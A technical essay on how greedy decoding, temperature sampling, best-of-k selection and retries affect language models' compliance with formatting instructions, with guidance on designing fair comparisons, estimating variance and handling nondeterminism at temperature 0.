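In the same study, asking the model to revise any summary that missed the target by more than 10% worked much better for the hard targets. Up to five revisions raised compliance to 92.8% for 200 words and 63.3% for 50 tokens. For 200 words, this takes an average of about 2.7 summaries per transcript, including the first, compared with eight for the 74.2% in the table. Asking for a revision can raise p because it changes the prompt, while drawing another sample from the old prompt leaves p unchanged.

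Selection can still get closer than revision to an easy target. With a target of 50 words, the best of eight summaries missed by an average of 0.5 words, while the revised ones missed by 2.2, because revision stopped once a summary was within the accepted range. Combining the methods worked best. With three samples at every step, compliance with the 200-word target reached 87.8% after one revision and 99.6% after five.

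Rejection sampling also helped in a test with a wider range of constraints. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ten similar versions of each IFEval prompt and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but about 78% on this stricter measure. Rejection sampling was the most effective of the three remedies they tried, lifting the small Qwen3-4B above Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

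Extra samples can make a large difference when a model must pass every version. If a model passes each of ten versions independently with probability 0.9, it passes all ten 35% of the time. With two independent attempts per version and a perfect checker, that rises to 90%.

### Does greedy evaluation hide an ability?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that judging a model by one greedy reply hides its ability to follow instructions. They tested this on InstruSum, a benchmark that pairs news articles with requests for a particular kind of summary. From each request they derived a length range, words to include, phrases to avoid, and a style or layout. They scored each summary from 0 to 1 on each of the four constraints. A language model also scored how well the summary matched the article and a human-written reference. A summary succeeded if all five scores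 reached fixed thresholds.

The experiment compared greedy decoding, one sample at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and 4 to 32 samples with the same settings. When there were several samples, a program multiplied each summary's four constraint scores and kept the summary with the highest product, using the fifth score to break ties.

| Model | Success, greedy | Success, best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 49% | 68% |
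| LLaMA-3 | 48% | 64% |
| Gemma-2 | 45% | 58% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 | 34% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 33% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 30% | 35% |

Length and style improved most. For LLaMA-3, the average length score rose from 0.63 to 0.72 and the style score from 0.58 to 0.69, while the score for avoiding phrases rose only from 0.87 to 0.90.

These results compare eight samples with one greedy reply, so they cannot show whether sampling itself follows instructions better. Success rates for the single-sample condition would help, but Joshi and colleagues do not report them alongside these results. Mixtral-8x22B's 68% with eight samples is compatible with a single-sample rate as low as 13%, if every request has the same chance of success per sample, or as high as 68%, if each request either always succeeds or always fails. A single sample could therefore do much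 worse or much better than the greedy reply's 49%.

The selection also had an advantage that ordinary users would lack, because it used the same scores that defined success and broke ties using a human-written summary of the same article.

Some of the paper's numbers may not be measurements. In a related experiment, models classified the sentiment and sarcasm of short texts, and the figure that plots accuracy against the number of samples is labelled a placeholder in its caption. According to the text beside it, LLaMA-3 8B "may move" from about 55% to 75% on a sentiment task, but a later figure shows a gain of about 6 points from 16 samples. The summarisation table is not labelled a placeholder, but its largest gains are 16 and 19 points, while the text gives them as 10 to 13. The exact size of the result is therefore doubtful, though its direction is plausible.

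Another reason the classification experiment is weak evidence about format is that it used a majority vote among the samples. Voting needs no checker, but it generally helps only when the right label is the most common one, while best-of-k can succeed with a single compliant reply out of eight.

Joshi and colleagues are right, however, that one greedy reply can't reveal p. In the earlier three-sentence example, greedy decoding fails although p is 0.58, and that failure looks the same as one where p is 0. Best-of-k would fix only the first. Intermediate values of p can be common, as in RuLES, where 71% of cases passed on some samples and failed on others. A few samples give only a rough estimate of p, since a prompt with p = 0.3 fails eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

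### Which temperature suits several samples?

The best temperature for a single reply is often too low when sampling several. The earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard prompts, here with the hard ones at 0.3, shows why.

| Decoding | One reply | Best of 2 | Best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 82.9% | 85.7% | 94.8% |
| T = 1 | 82.0% | 90.0% | 98.8% |
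| T = 1.5 | 77.4% | 90.7% | 99.5% |

With one reply, a high temperature causes too many mistakes on the easy prompts. With eight, the checker discards the replies with mistakes, so the higher chance of success on the hard prompts matters more. Each reply in the example involves only one decision, so the example doesn't show the damage that a high temperature does to long texts.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied this choice by testing four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what characters believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate fell from 1 as the temperature rose if the greedy answer was right, and rose from 0 to a single peak before falling if it was wrong.

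These peaks lie at different temperatures, so spreading the samples over several may help. The best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers chose one temperature to suit each k.

Mixing temperatures leaves fewer samples for each one. Suppose two prompts each have a success rate of 0.2 at their own best temperature and almost 0 at the other's. Splitting ten samples evenly between the two temperatures gives each prompt a 67% chance of at least one success. If a temperature in between has a success rate of 0.12 on both prompts, using it for all ten samples raises that chance to 72%. If its success rate is only 0.08, the chance is 57% and the split is better. As a rough rule, the single temperature is better if its success rate is more than half the peak rate.

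Orly and colleagues also show why the right temperature depends on k. With eight samples, a prompt with p = 0.9 succeeds almost regardless of temperature, and one with p = 0.001 almost always fails. Temperature matters most for prompts with p near 0.12, and that value falls as k grows.

None of their tasks measured format compliance, so the best temperatures for it may differ. It seems sensible to start between 0.7 and 1.0 and adjust using a small set of one's own prompts. At T = 1.3, several of La Rosa's models often produced strings of unrelated words, and extra samples would only partly offset this.

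### Retrying only after a failure

Drawing all k samples at once is wasteful when the first one complies. A program can instead check each reply and sample again only if it fails. The average number of attempts is then:

no limit: 1 / p

at most k attempts: (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

With p = 0.3 and a limit of eight attempts, stopping at the first success takes 3.1 attempts on average and has the same 94% chance of success as drawing all eight samples. With p = 0.8, the average is 1.25. The limit is needed because sampling would otherwise never stop on a prompt with p = 0.

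The first attempt can be greedy, as long as the retries are sampled. In the example of 100 prompts, greedy decoding passes the 80 easy ones on the first attempt. Up to seven samples at T = 1 then fix 92% of the rest, which brings the total to 98.4%. This takes an average of 1.6 attempts per prompt, compared with eight for the 98.8% in the table.

Best-of-k has two advantages over retrying. The program can generate the samples at the same time, so the user waits for about one reply instead of several in a row. It can also choose the best of several compliant replies, such as the clearest three-sentence answer. Retrying stops at the first reply that passes.

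When repeated samples keep failing, a better next step is to change the prompt. *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system that uses compliance scores to rewrite the prompt, then generates again. Where compliance improved, the improvement took 2.38 rounds on average. Rewriting differs from resampling the same prompt because each new prompt has its own success probability p.

### When the checker is wrong

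Best-of-k is limited by its checker. A program that only counts sentences will accept three sentences of nonsense, just as the checker in the earlier example accepted replies that repeated the required keywords. The risk is smaller here because selection doesn't train the model to exploit the checker, but best-of-k will still choose a poor reply that passes over a good one that fails.

For constraints such as a friendly tone, the checker usually has to be another language model, and its mistakes matter most on the hardest prompts. Suppose it accepts every compliant reply and 10% of non-compliant ones. If each sample has a 50% chance of complying (p = 0.5), 91% of the accepted replies comply. If the chance is 10% (p = 0.1), only 53% do, because far more of the replies it checks are non-compliant. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept at least one, but doesn't make an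 accepted reply more likely to comply.

Checkers can also be too strict. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), an automated checker judged whether 200 outputs followed their formatting instructions. A manual review found that the disputed failures came from strict readings of vague requirements, such as being concise. A program using such a checker would keep retrying even after it had a good reply.

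A checker works better when it uses code for whatever a program can count and a language model for the rest. *VerIF* (2025) combined the two to reward a model during training, and the model scored 84.5% on IFEval. It scored 74.7% when trained without the language-model judge, and 76.2% or 81.7% in two versions trained without the code. This is a training result, so the benefit for selecting samples could differ.

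A checker cannot verify compliance with some instructions from the reply alone. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. Two models could give identical replies even if only one of them read the files that way, so a checker would need a record of each model's actions to determine which one complied.

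## How can the effect of decoding be told apart from the effect of the prompt?

A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's message. A developer runs some format tests with greedy decoding and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and 70% of the replies comply. A colleague runs the same tests with sampling at T = 1 and adds "Follow every formatting instruction exactly" to the system prompt, and 78% comply. Because both the decoding method and the prompt changed, the 8-point gap can't be attributed to sampling alone. Sampling could even have reduced compliance while the added instruction raised it.

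A system prompt can distort the comparison even if it doesn't mention format. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), giving models a role to play lowered their compliance with some IFEval-type constraints more than others. The role interfered mainly with constraints that competed with the content the role called for.

*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) has the same flaw. It compares four ways of writing a request, but it used T = 0.7 for the unstructured requests and T = 0 for the other three kinds. The paper acknowledges the problem and treats the gap in scores between structured and unstructured requests as an upper limit on the benefit of structure. This is right if T = 0.7 lowered the scores for unstructured requests, but if it raised them, the benefit is larger than the gap.

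### Crossing prompts with decoders

The remedy is a crossed design, which runs every decoding setting with every prompt on the same tasks. Suppose the full set of runs gives these compliance rates, with the differences in points:

| System prompt | Greedy | Sampling, T = 1 | Decoding effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| Strict | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Prompt effect | +10 | +16 | |

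The differences follow from three definitions:

decoding effect = sampling − greedy, with the same prompt

prompt effect = strict − plain, with the same decoder

interaction = decoding effect with the strict prompt − decoding effect with the plain prompt

Sampling lowered compliance by 8 points with the plain prompt and by 2 with the strict one, an average of 5. The strict prompt raised compliance by an average of 13 points. The flawed comparison combined these two average effects, which made sampling appear to have an 8-point advantage (13 − 5).

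The interaction is −2 − (−8) = 6 points, so the strict prompt removed most of the loss from sampling. The average decoding effect of −5 points would mislead users of either prompt. In the earlier summary experiment, prefilling produced an interaction of about the same size, reducing the loss caused by a higher temperature from 7.5 points to 1.6.

With more prompts or decoders, each cell of the table has its own interaction:

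interaction in a cell = cell − row average − column average + overall average

In the two-by-two table, this gives 1.5 points, positive or negative, in each cell, which is a quarter of the 6 points above. A paper should therefore state which definition it uses.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) applied the cell formula to prompts and models in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 replies for each combination of model and prompt. The prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, the choice of model 41%, and their interaction 12%.

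The prompt explained only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. Differences between replies from the same model to the same prompt explained 34%, so someone comparing one reply per prompt could easily mistake chance for a prompt effect. All the models ran at their default settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of decoding from that of the model.

A study that leaves out some combinations of prompt and decoding setting can't measure whether the effect of one depends on the other. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026), which used models to generate survey answers, tested its original prompt at three temperatures but a shortened prompt only at T = 1. The results therefore can't show whether temperature matters less with the shortened prompt.

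At high temperature, so many of one model's answers in that experiment were unusable that some groups had nine people left or none. Format tests can also produce unusable replies, which should count as failures. Dropping them would hide failures and mean that the two decoders were compared on different tasks.

The runs should also cover the same questions over the same period. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), the prompt variants ran after the baseline and weren't matched to it by question, so the paper draws no conclusion about which prompt works better. Every retry in that study included the error message from the failed attempt, so the results can't separate the benefit of the message from the benefit of trying again.

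### What has to stay the same

Several settings that users rarely see can also differ between two runs:

| What to keep fixed and report | How a difference could distort the result |
| --- | --- |
| Chat template (the markers around each message) | If a marker is missing, the model may continue the user's text instead of answering it |
| Prefilled words | The reply may already contain a required opening |
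| Top-p, top-k and min-p | The software may apply default values when a request leaves them out |
| Token cap | A cap cuts off more of the longer replies, which are often the sampled ones |
| Stop rules | A rule that ends the reply at a blank line would cut three paragraphs to one |
| Model version | A provider may attach the same name to a newer model |
| Checker | Loose scoring passes some replies that strict scoring fails |

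Raw replies are also worth saving. Zhan and colleagues had to leave two Gemini models out of their main results because the extracted text averaged about three words, even when the prompt asked for 12. They had not kept the raw replies, so they couldn't rule out an error in how their program extracted the text.

Providers sometimes make it impossible to use the same decoding settings for every model. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) planned to test 16 models on programming problems at T = 0.3 and top-p 0.9. The Claude models did not accept both settings together, so the researchers set only the temperature for them, and o4-mini accepted neither setting. These differences make it harder to compare the models with one another, but comparing decoders within one model can still be fair.

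A service may also ignore a setting without returning an error, as OpenRouter does for Claude Opus 4.7. A quick check is to send the same open-ended request ten times at temperature 0. If the replies already differ within the first few words, the service is probably sampling.

### Why each method needs equal tuning

The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose ten sampler settings and greedy decoding all have a true compliance rate of 80%, and chance typically moves each measured rate by 1 point. The best of the ten sampler settings will score about 81.5% on average. Greedy decoding has only one setting, so it will average 80% and seem worse, although it is just as good.

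Unequal tuning was part of a dispute over min-p, a truncation rule introduced in a 2024 paper that claimed it gave better and more varied text than other methods. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and disagreed. In one of the original tests, a language model judged creative writing produced with each method. For this test, the original researchers tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for sampling with temperature alone.

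Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tried four sampling methods at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six values for each truncation setting and three random seeds. To make the comparison fair, they randomly drew the same number of settings for each method, varying that number from 1 to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods.

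The min-p researchers replied that this test used a prompt layout meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with the standard layout and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher for 2 of 12 models. The conclusion is more convincing after the second run because it held under both layouts for most models.

The original analysis of human ratings left out a third of the scores, which were for sampling with temperature alone. Schaeffer and colleagues included them and made 12 comparisons between min-p and the other methods. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% threshold, but only one did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 12 independent tests of equally good methods would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time.

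Several experiments described earlier found that min-p can still help at very high temperatures. Those experiments compared methods at the same temperature, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' GSM8K test compared each method at its best. Someone who can lower the temperature may therefore gain little from min-p. However, none of the tests in this dispute measured format compliance.

To compare sampling methods fairly on format compliance, a researcher would try the same number of settings for each method, choose each method's best setting on one group of tasks, and measure compliance on another. Using a separate group also makes the comparison with greedy decoding fair, because a setting that scored well by luck on the first group has no advantage on the second.

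### How much can a prompt change compliance?

Small changes to a prompt can move compliance by 10 or 20 points, more than most decoding effects measured at ordinary temperatures. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) started with 90 IFEval prompts, each with a writing task and a format constraint. Mittal added another task, such as an arithmetic problem or an article to summarise, and measured whether the reply still met the constraint.

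A second version of the prompt made the constraint more prominent by putting it first, under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ending with a reminder to follow it. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for the prominent version.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
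| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% / 94.8% | 78.5% / 91.5% | 81.9% / 90.0% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% / 92.6% | 72.2% / 100% | 70.4% / 98.1% |
| Article to summarise | 77.5% / 98.4% | 78.9% / 100% | 86.8% / 100% |

Compliance fell as low as 66.7% with the ordinary prompt but stayed between 90% and 100% with the prominent one. The prominent prompt raised compliance by an average of 13 to 18 points, depending on the model. Constraints on the end of a reply seemed the most fragile. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points but didn't change its compliance with word bans. Each kind of constraint had only six prompts, so these figures are rough.

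The prominent prompt also left out the original writing task. With one arithmetic problem, replies averaged 317 tokens for the prominent prompt and 624 for the ordinary one, so some of the gain may come from the model having less to write.

Another of Mittal's experiments isolates the effect of the reminder better, because it tested prompts combining up to five constraints with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of only 1.7 to 5.8 points, and its effect ranged from −20 to +25 points across combinations. Each combination had only ten prompts, so much of that range could be due to chance.

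The paper also reports that o4-mini's accuracy on mathematics fell from 93% to 27% when the prompt included a format constraint. But the 93% is for one problem without a constraint, and the 27% is for three problems with a constraint. For a single problem, the constraint lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. Without a run on three problems without a constraint, we can't tell how much of the larger drop came from the extra problems.

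Mittal describes all the runs as greedy, but o4-mini ran without a temperature setting because the service did not accept one. The paper also quotes its system prompt in two slightly different forms. These details make the experiment harder to repeat but don't undermine the main result.

### Rewording the same constraint

Even a paraphrase can matter. Earlier results from Zhan and colleagues showed that "Avoid using any number of words other than N" worked badly as a way to request exactly N words. In a later test with nine models, some positive wordings also did much worse than the simplest one:

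| Wording | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

Chance explains little of these gaps. In a related test with eleven models, two runs of the simplest wording gave compliance rates of 49.5% and 49.2%. Unclear wording also seems an unlikely explanation. Five people agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often than with the simplest wording.

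The best wording depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with the simplest wording, 35.7% when the number came at the end, and 83.0% with "Avoid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with the simplest wording and with the number at the end, but worse with "Avoid". With another wording, "Use no word count except N", 24% of model pairs changed order in the ranking.

In a test of JSON output, the "avoid" wording raised average compliance from 13.1% to 20.6%. Nearly all of the rise came from one of the six models, GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%. DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3%. An average prompt effect can therefore hide opposite effects in different models, as an average decoding effect can.

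If the wording of a prompt can change which model does better, it might also change which decoding method does better. Zhan and colleagues kept the decoding settings fixed for each model, so their results can't show whether it does.

Small changes to the constraint itself also affect compliance. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for texts with limits from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail. Prompts with slightly different limits therefore can't be treated as different wordings of one constraint.

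GPT-5's score on IFEval fell from 95.9% to about 78% under a stricter form of the test, which required it to pass all ten versions of a prompt. Occasional random slips could account for the whole drop, without any sensitivity to wording, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Distinguishing random slips from sensitivity to wording would require several replies to each version.

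### How many tasks and samples are enough?

The most precise comparison is a paired one. For each task, subtract the greedy compliance rate from the sampled one, then average the differences over all n tasks. With k samples per task, the variance of this average is about:

variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / n

The between-task variance measures how much the true decoding effect varies from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much the measured difference for one task varies by chance when k is 1. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the result.

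Suppose the between-task variance is 0.04 and the within-task variance is 0.06. With IFEval's 541 prompts, the margins in percentage points are:

| Samples per task | Margin for similar new tasks | Margin for these 541 tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 0 |

When estimating performance on similar new tasks, going from 1 sample per prompt to 4 helps, but going from 4 to 16 changes little, because more samples can't reduce the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the test. That uncertainty doesn't matter if only these 541 prompts are of interest, so the between-task variance drops out of the formula.

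A margin of error of 1 point for new tasks would require about 1,700 tasks with 16 samples each, or 3,800 tasks with one sample each. Using one sample per task needs far fewer replies, but someone has to write and check the extra tasks.

The interaction has a wider margin of error than either decoding effect because it is the difference between the two. If each effect has a margin of 2.7 points and their errors are independent, the interaction has a margin of 3.8 points. In the invented two-by-two table, the 6-point interaction would exceed its margin, but the 2-point decoding effect with the strict prompt would not.

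*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two sources of uncertainty data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, data noise was larger at T = 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at T = 0.8. Repeated samples should therefore help more at higher temperatures.

Wang also estimates how much pairing and repetition help on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If each of two models answers each problem once and the analysis ignores which problems each one solved, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many replies reduces it to between 2 and 4.

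A small pilot can provide the two variances needed to plan a larger test. When k is small, however, the spread of the task averages also includes some chance variation, so it needs a correction:

between-task variance = variance of the task averages − within-task variance / k

On a mathematics test with five replies per problem, Wang's estimate was typically off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 problems.

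Average compliance is also not always the right measure to compare. In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard prompts, T = 0.5 was best for a single reply, but T = 1.5 was best for choosing from eight. Wang warns that this can happen when a setting changes how varied the replies are, as temperature does. Anyone who plans to use best-of-k should therefore measure compliance after the best of the k replies has been chosen.

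### Repeated samples are not new tasks

Sixteen replies to each of 541 prompts make 8,656 replies. Treating them as independent tasks would give a margin of 0.7 points in the example above, when the correct margin for new tasks is 1.8. In the extreme case, if all 8,656 replies answered the one question about the tides, they would measure compliance on that prompt very precisely but provide almost no information about other prompts.

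The 2026 programming test by Zhou and colleagues measured the error caused by treating all runs as independent. It ran 16 models on 99 problems with two prompts, repeating each combination five times. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times, so the extra runs added little information about new problems. Assuming independence made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems alone.

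Those runs used T = 0.3. At higher temperatures, fewer problems would probably give the same result five times in a row, and repetition would help more.

Mittal's intervals have the same weakness. The analysis pools three greedy runs of the same 90 prompts into 270 results, which gives a margin of 3.7 points for DeepSeek without an added task. But repeated greedy replies to one prompt are nearly identical, so the margin for new prompts should be about 6.4 points.

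Resampling whole tasks avoids the problem. A program draws 541 tasks at random from the original 541, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each task it draws. It calculates the decoding effect from those replies, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Rana resampled prompts this way for the banned-word questions.

### Why temperature 0 can still vary

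Greedy decoding can give different outputs between runs because the token scores can change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives a total that rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after adding 0.0027.

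The order can depend on the type and number of graphics processors and on the batch, the group of requests that the software processes together. On a hosted service, the batch may include other people's requests, so users can't fully control it.

When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can change which one is picked. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once the runs pick different words, the rest of their output can differ too.

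The table shows the standard deviation of greedy decoding results with bfloat16 across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size.

| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on MATH500 | Reply length on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 1.0 point | 9,190 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 1.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0.8 points | 211 tokens |
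| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 119 tokens |

The two R1-Distill models reason before they answer, so a small early difference can grow over thousands of tokens. The variation on AIME also looks large because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the variation was about 1 point for all four models. With 32-bit arithmetic, it nearly disappeared.

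These figures measure accuracy, and format compliance may vary by a different amount. Still, a 1-point difference between one greedy run and one sampled run is too small to trust, especially if the runs used different machines.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities changed between repeated runs. They repeated each run 50 times on a single processor, with four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and tracked the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across the four models and four types of processor.

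Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most. With only two possible tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p × (1 − p) times the change in the gap. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1.

Under greedy decoding, rounding errors should therefore not change a required opening that has a probability of 0.99. But if the model is almost equally likely to stop after the third sentence or start a fourth, the output may comply on one run and fail on the next. Sampling has the same rounding errors, but their effect is usually small compared with that of random sampling itself.

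### A protocol for a fair test

The steps below use IFEval's 541 prompts, but any set of tasks with a reliable checker would work. The model must support both greedy decoding and an adjustable temperature.

1. Set aside 100 prompts for pilot runs and tuning, and keep the other 441 for the final test.
2. Write three wordings of each constraint, such as a short instruction, a longer one, and the short one with a reminder at the end. Ask someone else to confirm that all three require the same thing.
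3. Choose greedy decoding, T = 0.5 and T = 1, and turn truncation off explicitly. To compare truncation methods as well, give each the same number of settings and choose between them on the 100 prompts.
4. Fix the system prompt and everything in the table of settings above. Save the exact text that the model receives, including the chat template.
5. Run a pilot with five samples per prompt on some of the 100 prompts. Estimate the two variances and use the formula to check that the final test can detect a difference large enough to matter.
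6. Run every decoding setting with every wording, in random order and on the same hardware. Two greedy replies and four samples at each temperature make ten replies per prompt and wording, or 13,230 in all. With the variances used above, the margin for each decoding effect would be about 2.2 points.
7. Score all the replies with the same strict checker. Count empty, cut-off and unreadable replies as failures, and record how many there are of each.
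8. For each prompt and wording, subtract the greedy compliance rate from the sampled one. Average over the prompts to get the decoding effect for that wording, then compare the wordings to get the interactions.
9. Resample whole prompts to get the intervals, keeping all the wordings and replies for a prompt together. Compare each decoding effect with the difference between the two greedy runs.
10. Report the compliance rate for every combination of wording and decoder, so that readers with a fixed prompt can look up the wording closest to their own.
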